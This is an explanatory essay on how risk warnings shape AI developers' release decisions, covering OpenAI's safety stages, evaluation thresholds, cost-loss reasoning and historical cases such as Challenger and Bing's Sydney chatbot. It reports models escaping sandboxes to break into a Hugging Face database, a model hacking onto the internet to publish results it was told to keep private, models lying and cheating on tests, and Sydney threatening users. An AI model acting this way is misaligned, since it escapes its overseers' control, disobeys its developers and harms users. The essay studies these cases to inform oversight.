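# How warnings about AI model risks affect developers' release decisions

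## How a release decision is made, and what counts as a warning

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and then decide whether, when and to whom to release them. Before a release, the company tests the model, its staff use it, and outside specialists may examine it. Any of these people can find a reason to expect harm, for example that the model might help someone break into a bank's computers or might encourage a distressed user to hurt himself. Such information counts as a warning if, before the harm happens, it reaches the people who decide on the release. Between 2023 and 2026, developers had many kinds of warnings before well-known launches. Some delayed or withheld a model, and others launched on schedule.

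### From training to release

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the path from research to release into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment is release in the ordinary sense, to people and organisations outside the company. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

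The protections change along the way. Early in training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), so it relies on containment: virtual machines, no live internet access, and a perimeter that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the network. It also has its strongest models try to break out, to test this containment. OpenAI added much of this after July 2026, when models it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

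Evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, begin in the research stage and continue until launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. Testers use the best tools available and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since users may later find ways to get better results from the same model.

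OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet Californian and European law, repeats that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, but also says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability. Both can be true if the test is much easier than the dangerous task, because a model that fails the easy version will probably fail the hard one, but this inference depends on how well the test is chosen. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the ability out, even without direct evidence that the model had it.

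Red-teaming happens alongside the evaluations. Testers act as hostile users and try to provoke harmful behavior, for instance by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Evaluations measure what a model can do, while red-teaming mostly tests whether the safeguards on those abilities would hold up against a hostile user.

During internal deployment, before anyone outside the company has used a model, OpenAI employees can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, particularly for attempts to get around security limits or send data where it should not go.

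The last step is launch, after which developers continue to monitor the model. OpenAI uses classifiers (small models that flag suspicious activity), human reviewers and investigations, and it also learns of problems from users, regulators and the press. A warning that arrives after launch can still lead to new safeguards or a withdrawal, but people are already using the model by then.

### Who advises, who decides, who oversees

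The test results go into a report on the model's abilities, and a second report covers the planned safeguards and the risk that remains with them. Both go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from several departments. Under the OpenAI framework, the group can recommend deployment or ask for more testing. If it finds the safeguards too weak, it can propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It aims to keep its recommendations as targeted as the risk allows, with as little disruption as possible.

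The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the go or no-go decision, accepts any remaining risk, and is free to disagree with the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and names its chair. The people who pass on a warning are therefore appointed by the person who receives it, though that need not make them timid.

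The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions. It can review them and demand reports, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI turned the committee into an independent board body in 2024, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that it would be able to postpone a release until the model met safety criteria. On paper this is a veto, but it affects a release only if the committee learns of the problem in time and chooses to act.

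The public learns the outcome mainly through a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers usually publish it on the day of release, which is too late for readers to influence the decision.

A safety case is more demanding because it requires a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases. OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". When a safety case is required, a doubt that the people who want to go ahead cannot answer is a gap in their argument,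 whereas otherwise the person raising the doubt often has to show that the system is dangerous.

### Capability thresholds

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ordinary risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it measures the risk. The main way AI developers try to do this is by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say in advance that they will require stronger safeguards. The UK government has recommended that developers set such thresholds and be ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place. Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that link levels of ability to safeguards and decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, lists commitments to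 halt development under certain conditions among the features of these policies.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds: a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI halts further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's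 *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August 2026 that the company was looking to change the framework.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model that crosses a given capability threshold must have the next set. "ASL-3" therefore refers to the protections around a model, while OpenAI's "High" refers to what a model can do. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are closer to OpenAI's scheme because they mark abilities that could cause severe harm if the company took no countermeasures.

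All these thresholds are set at catastrophic harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its 2026 governance document sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A chatbot that flatters users in a mental-health crisis, or an image tool that undresses people in photographs, can do a great deal of harm without coming near any of them. A warning about such a product may be specific, correct and urgent without being launch-blocking, meaning that the developer's own rules stop the release until someone resolves the finding.

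### Five kinds of warning

A forecast states or implies a probability and a time, as in "There is a one in five chance that criminals will use this model in a ransomware attack within six months." After six months, anyone can look up whether the attack happened. Forecasts this precise about a particular model are easy to use, and easy to score once enough of their deadlines have passed.

An evaluation result measures what a model can do. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined from preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. The likelihood of harm also depends on who gets access to the model and how well the safeguards work, so someone still has to judge how likely such capabilities are to lead to harm.

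Experts sometimes have doubts they cannot quantify. For example, a virologist might read a model's answers and think they would help a novice more than the scores suggest, but be unable to say how much more. OpenAI's testers had roughly this kind of unquantified doubt about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Such a warning is hard to weigh against a launch date and good metrics, but it may rest on things no metric captures.

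An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong and might go wrong again, perhaps on a larger scale. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives an example from 2026. OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The incident shows that this behaviour is possible, but leaves open whether it was a fluke.

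The remaining kind is an objection by staff or outsiders, such as an employee's letter telling the executives that one week of testing is too short for such a powerful model. An objection may contain no new facts about the model, only a disagreement with the executives about how much risk is acceptable. Under its framework, OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation and commits to track and investigate such reports, but it makes no such commitment for objections to decisions that followed the rules.

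The kinds overlap in practice. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so it was a test result and an incident at once.

### What a developer can do in response

- It can release the model unchanged, because it judges the warning mistaken, finds the risk acceptable, or never properly considers it.
- It can add safeguards, such as stricter refusals or more monitoring. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026 added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security.
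- It can limit access to users it has vetted, restrict how much each of them can do, or leave out the riskiest functions.
- It can delay. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
- It can withhold the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.
- It can roll back, which means taking away a model or an update that people already use. OpenAI did this inside the company after the GitHub incident, then put the model back to work with better safeguards.

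Delaying a model and withholding it can be hard to tell apart, because a company that withholds a model today can release it, or a similar one, next quarter. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company can roll back a model only after releasing it, and by then some people may rely on it.

### Decisions on internal deployment

Developers publish much less about how they decide to deploy a model internally. OpenAI's governance document covers external deployment, and internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The older Preparedness Framework covers somewhat more. It includes major new agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and it requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. The September guidelines on safety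 cases apply to reinforcement learning and don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. In the November post, OpenAI writes that its determinations at each stage "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, so the group might never see some of them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on models in internal use. California's law SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and file regular summaries, and the European Union's code of practice asks developers how they use a model to build others. Neither specifies what information developers must give. Transformer points out that the Californian summaries are also private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contain anything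 of substance. The GitHub incident became public when OpenAI chose to disclose it, at least ten weeks after it happened.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, which uses the company forbids, and who has access. They concede that publishing this could give away trade secrets or push competitors to speed up, and suggest publishing short summaries while reserving the sensitive parts for regulators and auditors, which seems sensible. But their table of example disclosures has no entry for who approved an internal deployment, on what evidence, or over whose objections, and one would need those facts to trace a warning to a decision.

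Outside assessors may bring some of this to light. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo plans two public reports. According to the terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material but cannot demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees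 and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Under these terms, assessors can get test scores and monitoring logs, but mostly not the misgivings an engineer shares in a chat thread.

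## Why an accurate forecast can leave a decision unchanged

A chief executive who receives an accurate warning in time may still release the model on schedule, without being careless or badly informed. Weather forecasters worked out one explanation decades ago, when they tried to measure whether better forecasts left anyone better off.

### Quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency, meaning it expresses what the forecaster believes; quality, meaning it matches what happens; and value, meaning it helps someone make a better decision. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is one aspect of quality. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts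 can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

A forecaster can have a high success rate and still be useless. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a study of intelligence failures, Betts (1978) repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him predicting war, and he told them they were mistaken. By his own count he was wrong only twice. If he made one prediction a year, he was right about 96% of the time, but his two misses were presumably the world wars.

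Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, measure a forecast's value to a user on a scale from 0, for knowing only how often an event usually happens, to 1, for having an infallible forecast. They compared two products of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day in Europe in the summer of 2014. One was a single detailed forecast, which gives a yes or no. The other was an ensemble, a set of forecasts in which the share predicting rain gives a probability. The ensemble was worth more to every kind of user. The single forecast was worth nothing to people whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive compared with the damage rain would do to them, and they would have done better to rely on the long-run average.

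The same forecast can be useful to one person but not to another. Murphy adds that the relation between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that a forecast can improve by some measures while becoming less valuable to the user.

### The cost-loss rule

These results come from a short piece of arithmetic that dates back to Ångström in 1922, according to *Predictability and economic value*, an ECMWF paper. A town faces a flood with probability p. If the flood comes and the town has done nothing, it loses L. Sandbags cost C and, for the moment, let them prevent the whole loss. Doing nothing costs the town p × L on average, while sandbags cost C whether the flood comes or not. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, or

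p > C / L

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. If sandbags cost $1 million and the flood would do $10 million of damage, the town should act once the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. If a much better forecast moves the estimate from 3% to 8%, the town learns a lot about the river but still should not buy the sandbags, because 8% is below the threshold. L can include human suffering as well as money, as Palmer and Richardson point out, but someone has to assign it a numerical value.

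The town buys its own sandbags and suffers its own floods. An AI developer that delays a model pays most of the cost of the delay itself, in lost sales and in ground lost to competitors who don't wait. If the model causes harm, other people suffer most of it. Call the developer's share of the loss s. Protective action also seldom works perfectly, so call the fraction of the loss that it prevents e. Doing nothing now costs the developer p × s × L on average. Acting costs C plus the harm that gets through anyway, which is p × (1 − e) × s × L. Acting is cheaper when

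p > C / (e × s × L)

If a filter stops only half the harm, the threshold doubles. If the developer bears a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises tenfold.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a company is about to release a model that might enable a harm of $10 billion. Delaying the release to fix the problem would cost $200 million and prevent the harm completely, so e is 1. The company would bear 5% of the harm, or $500 million, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

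For society as a whole, including the company, delay is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds 2% ($200 million divided by $10 billion). For the company alone, the threshold is 40% ($200 million divided by $500 million).

Suppose experts think, before any testing, that 1% of models like the one a company is developing would cause a particular harm. The company runs a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and it flags this model. Out of 1,000 such models, 10 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 9 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Since 9 of the 108 flagged models would be dangerous, the probability that this model would cause the harm is now about 8.3%.

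The test raised the estimated probability of harm eightfold to 8.3%, which is above the threshold at which delaying release is better for society. The expected harm is about $830 million, and a delay costs $200 million. But the company's share of that expected harm is only about $42 million, so it is about $158 million better off releasing the model than delaying it. Its decision therefore stays the same even if everyone in the company believes the forecast.

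Now suppose the company had already built safeguards, such as a monitoring system and a process for vetting users. Switching them on would work as well as the delay and cost $30 million instead of $200 million.

| Cost of acting | Society should act above | The company gains by acting above | Probability after the failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2% | 40% | 8.3% |
| $30 million | 0.3% | 6% | 8.3% |

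The same forecast now changes the company's decision, although nobody has made it more accurate.

But somebody has to pay for those safeguards before any warning arrives. Without them, the company releases every model, and society loses an average of $100 million per model, which is 1% of $10 billion. With them, the company acts on the 10.8% of models that fail the test, and only the dangerous models that pass it do harm. Society's average cost drops to about $13 million per model, a saving of $87 million, while the company itself saves about $1.3 million. If the safeguards cost $2 million per model, a company that considered only its own finances would not build them. As with the delay, the company would pay and society would get most of the benefit.

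The rule describes a decision-maker who cares only about average costs, while real executives care about other things too. An executive who would feel responsible for strangers' deaths acts as if s were close to 1. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so for the very largest harms, the share it pays shrinks as the harm grows.

### False alarms and base rates

In the example, 11 of every 12 failed tests come from harmless models. A developer that acted on every failed test would spend $2.4 billion on twelve delays, at $200 million each, to prevent one harm of $10 billion. That's a good bargain for society, but to people inside the company, most of the delays would look pointless.

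Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same arithmetic to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work at $10 an hour. A wolf that kills three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and if he is well calibrated, as many as 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms. On this reading, the boy may have done nothing wrong, and the villagers lost their flock because they judged each alarm by whether a wolf appeared.

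Roulston and Smith then ask how a forecaster should deal with villagers like these. If people obey warnings less often when more of them are false, it may help to warn less often. In the simplest version of their model, the best threshold for a cheap precaution is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used at the time for early warnings of severe weather. Raising the threshold helps much less with rare events. When the public is very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts hardly ever occur, a higher threshold cuts average costs by less than 5%. Confident forecasts of AI catastrophes would be similarly rare, so an evaluator who waits until she is fairly sure will seldom warn anyone.

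The example also depends heavily on the 1% base rate that the experts started from. If only one model in a thousand were dangerous, the same failed test would leave the probability at about 0.9%, and the delay would not be worthwhile even for society. If one in twenty were dangerous, the probability would rise to 32%, still not enough to change the company's decision. Meteorologists can get a base rate by counting past storms, but nobody can do that for risks such as biological attacks by novices with AI help. Two people can therefore fully accept a test result and still disagree in good faith about whether to act on it.

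In at least one well-known case, a false alarm seems to have discredited a later, correct warning. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it did in October, when the attack came. Betts writes that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility after May and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who expected no war. Betts's source for this is a private communication from another scholar, which is weak evidence for why Elazar lost the argument.

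A false alarm and a successful warning can look identical. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because he has lost the element of surprise, the analysts will seem to have been wrong. Similarly, a developer that withholds a dangerous model never finds out what would have happened if it had released it.

### Waiting for certainty

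The cost-loss rule assumes that the decision-maker has a probability and accepts it, but more often people dispute the probability. Betts argues that evidence of an attack is nearly always ambiguous, that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and that their psychology does more damage than any failure to find the relevant facts. He also doubts the usual remedies, appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, because each solves one problem and creates another.

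Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes what happens when planners insist on a clear signal. She borrows a four-step chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, in which a warning can fail at any step. The enemy does something that intelligence services may or may not notice, analysts interpret it, decision-makers choose whether to act, and their action may be right or wrong.

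Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Israel counted on 48 hours of clear warning, enough time to call up its reserves. Its analysts used a checklist, known as "the Concept", to conclude that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft and enough Scud missiles. Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year, so troops massing there looked normal. Days before the attack, Egypt announced that it was sending 20,000 reservists home. Israel saw most of the relevant movements but had a harmless explanation for each, and it began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

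The failure at Pearl Harbor came after warnings had been delivered. In December 1940 an American admiral in Hawaii warned that Japan would probably begin a war with an air strike on the base. On 27 November 1941 the Navy issued a formal war warning. An hour before the attack, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft, but the officer on duty assumed the planes were American and told them to disregard it. Copple concludes that the two commanders in Hawaii had ample warning and waited for more. That judgement partly reflects hindsight. By her own account, naval analysts expected the attack in Malaya, and a commander who put his forces on full alert at every sign of trouble would have faced repeated false alarms.

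Her remedy is to write military plans that can start while the warning is still ambiguous. UIA, which compiles an online encyclopedia of world problems, similarly argues that high-confidence warning of political crises is desirable but not always necessary for a useful response. When the first response takes few resources, an 8% chance is enough to justify it, however sure anyone feels. Reforms of this sort do wear off, though. After 1973, an Israeli commission recommended more room for dissent among analysts, but officials still dismissed Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack as "aspirational" more than a year before Hamas carried it out.

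Whether a warning changes a decision can also depend on who has the burden of proof, as in the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next day. They feared that freezing overnight temperatures would stiffen the rubber seals between the booster's segments. NASA managers challenged the evidence. The seals had been damaged on the coldest earlier flight, but also on a warm one. Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and withdrew the objection. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Thiokol's head of engineering later testified that his side had ended up trying to prove that the booster would fail, and had been unable to do so.

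In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol gradually came to treat seal damage as an acceptable risk because the shuttle had returned safely from several flights with damaged seals. She called this the normalization of deviance, and she rejects the view that managers knowingly gambled with lives. In her account, by January 1986 the people who wanted to stop the launch were making the unusual claim, and NASA's ordinary standards required them to support it with numbers they didn't have. Others put more weight on the pressure to keep to the launch schedule. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since schedule pressure does the most damage when objectors already bear the burden of proof.

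In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from the 23 shuttle launches before Challenger's last to estimate the risk of catastrophic seal failure. They put it at 13% or more at the temperature of that launch, against about 2% at 60°F (16°C). By then they knew to look at temperature, but even a rough version of their estimate would have changed the argument before the launch, because a 13% risk is reason enough to wait for a warmer day without proof that the seals would fail.

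### Who listens

Scholars of conflict prevention call this the warning-response problem. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) accepted that governments need early warning to prevent crises, but the problem they described is that governments have often had the warning and still missed the opportunity. Taking a warning seriously means having to decide what to do about it, and the available choices may all be unpleasant.

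*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats warning as a kind of persuasion. On this view, a correct warning can fail because the receiver distrusts the person who gives it or because it contradicts what he already believes. The months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fit this account well. According to Copple, American and British intelligence warned their governments three months ahead. Russia's troop movements toward the border were a further warning. Germany and France were still taken aback because they did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

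The form of a warning also matters. In the introduction to *Forecasting, Warning and Responding to Transnational Risks*, de Franco and Meyer (2011) recall a scene from the film *The Day After Tomorrow* in which a climate scientist gives diplomats a "vague if forceful" warning and fails to convince them. A precise probability might work better, and Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters state probabilities and let each user apply their own threshold.

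In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former policy official at the British Treasury recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly, and says that a minister's office would probably send back a paper containing a raw percentage as too technical. The essay adds that senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about, so they get very precise answers to questions they didn't ask. It also says numbers can reveal disagreement, because people in a meeting who use words like "likely" and "could" may believe they agree until one says 10% and another says 50%. This is the testimony of one insider, who was competing with forecasting platforms for funding, but it suggests a modest use for forecasts inside an AI company. Before a launch, the heads of safety and product could each write down the probability of a serious incident and the probability above which they would delay.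 They might find that they agree about the risk but disagree about how much risk justifies a delay.

### Preparedness that nobody notices

Cheap, ready safeguards make a warning easier to act on, but organisations can accept a warning without investing enough in them. In July 2004 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency held an exercise with officials in Louisiana about an imaginary Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow storm sent water over the levees of New Orleans, stranded large numbers of people and killed more than 60,000. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. Well over a thousand people died, far fewer than the exercise had assumed, and tens of thousands who had not left waited days for rescue. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the report of a congressional inquiry, found that the agencies had not finished putting Pam's lessons into practice. They still lacked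 much of what they needed to act on a warning they had accepted and rehearsed in detail.

Leaders may not act on an accurate forecast if voters don't reward them for preparing. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of American presidential elections. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 in damage. Their evidence is statistical, so other differences between the places that received the money could explain some of the pattern. The finding is still plausible, because people know who sent them a relief cheque but have no particular reason to thank anyone when their street doesn't flood.

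The American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo observed in *Warning Intelligence* that people remember failures such as Pearl Harbor, but successful warnings go unnoticed even inside government. It is rarely possible to prove that the forecast averted the disaster. This problem is worse for an employee who persuades an AI company to delay a launch, because her colleagues can calculate exactly what the delay cost.

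### Would a "warning shot" work better?

People who worry about advanced AI often hope that a warning shot, a visible but limited disaster, would persuade companies and governments to act where forecasts had not. This hope is reasonable under the cost-loss rule, because an accident can raise everyone's estimate of p. It can also raise s, because victims sue, customers leave and legislators write liability laws, and it can lower C if the public demands that every company slow down at once.

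History provides some evidence that striking events prompt action. Americans already knew in general terms about Soviet progress in rocketry, but the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 led Congress to pass a large programme of spending on science education within a year. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and went on to land on the Moon. AI companies have reacted to incidents too, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. AI systems are very good at some tasks and clumsy at others, so some will probably fail in public before any is capable of causing a much larger catastrophe.

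*Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the opposing case. The book argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone, and the essay argues that a smaller disaster is unlikely to prevent this. According to the essay, models had already lied to their developers, cheated on tests and tried to escape from laboratory settings, but people showed little concern. Each case seemed less alarming because it happened in a contrived experiment or only some of the time, and each made the next one less newsworthy. Vaughan's account of the shuttle seals is a good precedent, because engineers concluded from the damaged seals that the shuttle could survive such damage, when they should have served as a warning.

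If Anyone Builds It also expects people to draw the wrong lesson from a limited AI disaster. A system weak enough to cause only a limited disaster is not a superintelligence, so the disaster may not turn anyone against building one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the world now needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The essay cites COVID-19, which made the whole world think about dangerous viruses but left research that makes viruses more dangerous largely unrestricted. The essay acknowledges in its notes that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding this research. Sputnik can also support this view, because it led to a race, and a shock from AI might persuade a government that it has to go faster.

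Events in 2026 partly contradict the claim about a shrug, because OpenAI paused some of its training and withheld a finished model. But these were one company's decisions about its own systems, and *If Anyone Builds It* calls for governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Much of the disagreement about warning shots is about how large a response each side has in mind. An incident that loses a developer money and embarrasses it may well lead it to fix a sandbox. A far more frightening event might not be enough to bring about a worldwide halt, because C is enormous and falls on many parties at once.

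The two sides also differ over whether developers can learn from an accident. NASA's engineers understood every part of the Apollo capsule and could trace the fire's probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI companies can't do this because they train their models rather than design them part by part, so they retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. The contrast is fair for failures inside the model, such as a tendency to flatter disturbed users, but weaker for failures in the systems around it. If a model escapes through a badly configured network, engineers can find the flaw and fix it.

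Both sides can agree on the need for preparation. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the September 2001 attacks, and used the attacks to do it although Iraq was largely unconnected with them. Sputnik, too, helped people who had been asking for more federal money for science since the 1940s. People who have a plan ready tend to benefit from a shock, whether or not the plan suits the problem. A company that has no tested way to restrict a model when the accident happens must still choose between an expensive delay and carrying on.

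## Bing Chat, Bard and GPT-4o, 2023–2024: reviews under launch deadlines

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring it had an estimated 100 million users a month. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Google, which had not released its own chatbots to the public, hurried to launch competitors. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, after a week of safety tests that some of its own staff thought too short. Before each launch, people inside or close to the company said that the product or the testing wasn't ready. Most public knowledge of these warnings comes from newspaper reports based partly on internal documents and partly on accounts from anonymous employees.

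### Bing Chat

Microsoft began testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. In the replies Gupta posted, the chatbot answered a threat to report it by writing that nobody would listen and adding, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the customer service agent who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

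The forum has since closed, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) could not confirm that Gupta's transcript was authentic, though it closely resembles what other people saw after the launch. The transcript was a specific warning, since it showed the chatbot turning hostile when a user argued with it, but there is no sign that it reached anyone with a say in the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If his account is right, the people who decided on the launch never considered Gupta's complaint because they had not read it.

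Other warnings did reach Microsoft. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report of April 2023 reprinted by Communications Today, describes documents that Microsoft ethicists and other employees wrote around May 2022. They feared that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Some staff also argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got its facts wrong. These warnings came early enough to act on, but they were too broad for an executive to say what finding would confirm them or by when.

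Early in 2023, OpenAI urged Microsoft to slow down, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation recounted in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*. The Journal's unnamed sources said that OpenAI, which had built the model, warned that it needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Microsoft went ahead without waiting.

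Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, initially to a limited set of users. Within days they were posting screenshots of the chatbot insisting that the year was 2022 and telling someone who disagreed that they had "not been a good user", according to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2023). The chatbot also threatened to kill a professor at the Australian National University, Daily Maverick (2023) reported. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married, and the newspaper put the conversation on its front page. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. Jordi Ribas, a vice-president in charge of search, said that very long chats could confuse the model and produce a tone the company had not intended.

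OpenAI's reported warning came true in about a week. The bizarre replies unsettled people and embarrassed Microsoft, but no one seems to have been physically harmed. The ethicists' fears about disinformation and critical thinking are much harder to check, because no single incident at Bing could have confirmed or disproved them.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems of this kind "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, records that another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, had similarly told Axios that month that a company has to test such a product with people. They have a point, since millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers never think of. But Microsoft had already tested Sydney with people in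 India, and at least one of them had reported this problem. Microsoft eventually fixed it by putting the limit in place within ten days, and kept the product running, so it could probably have launched with the limit if anyone had connected the complaints from India to the launch.

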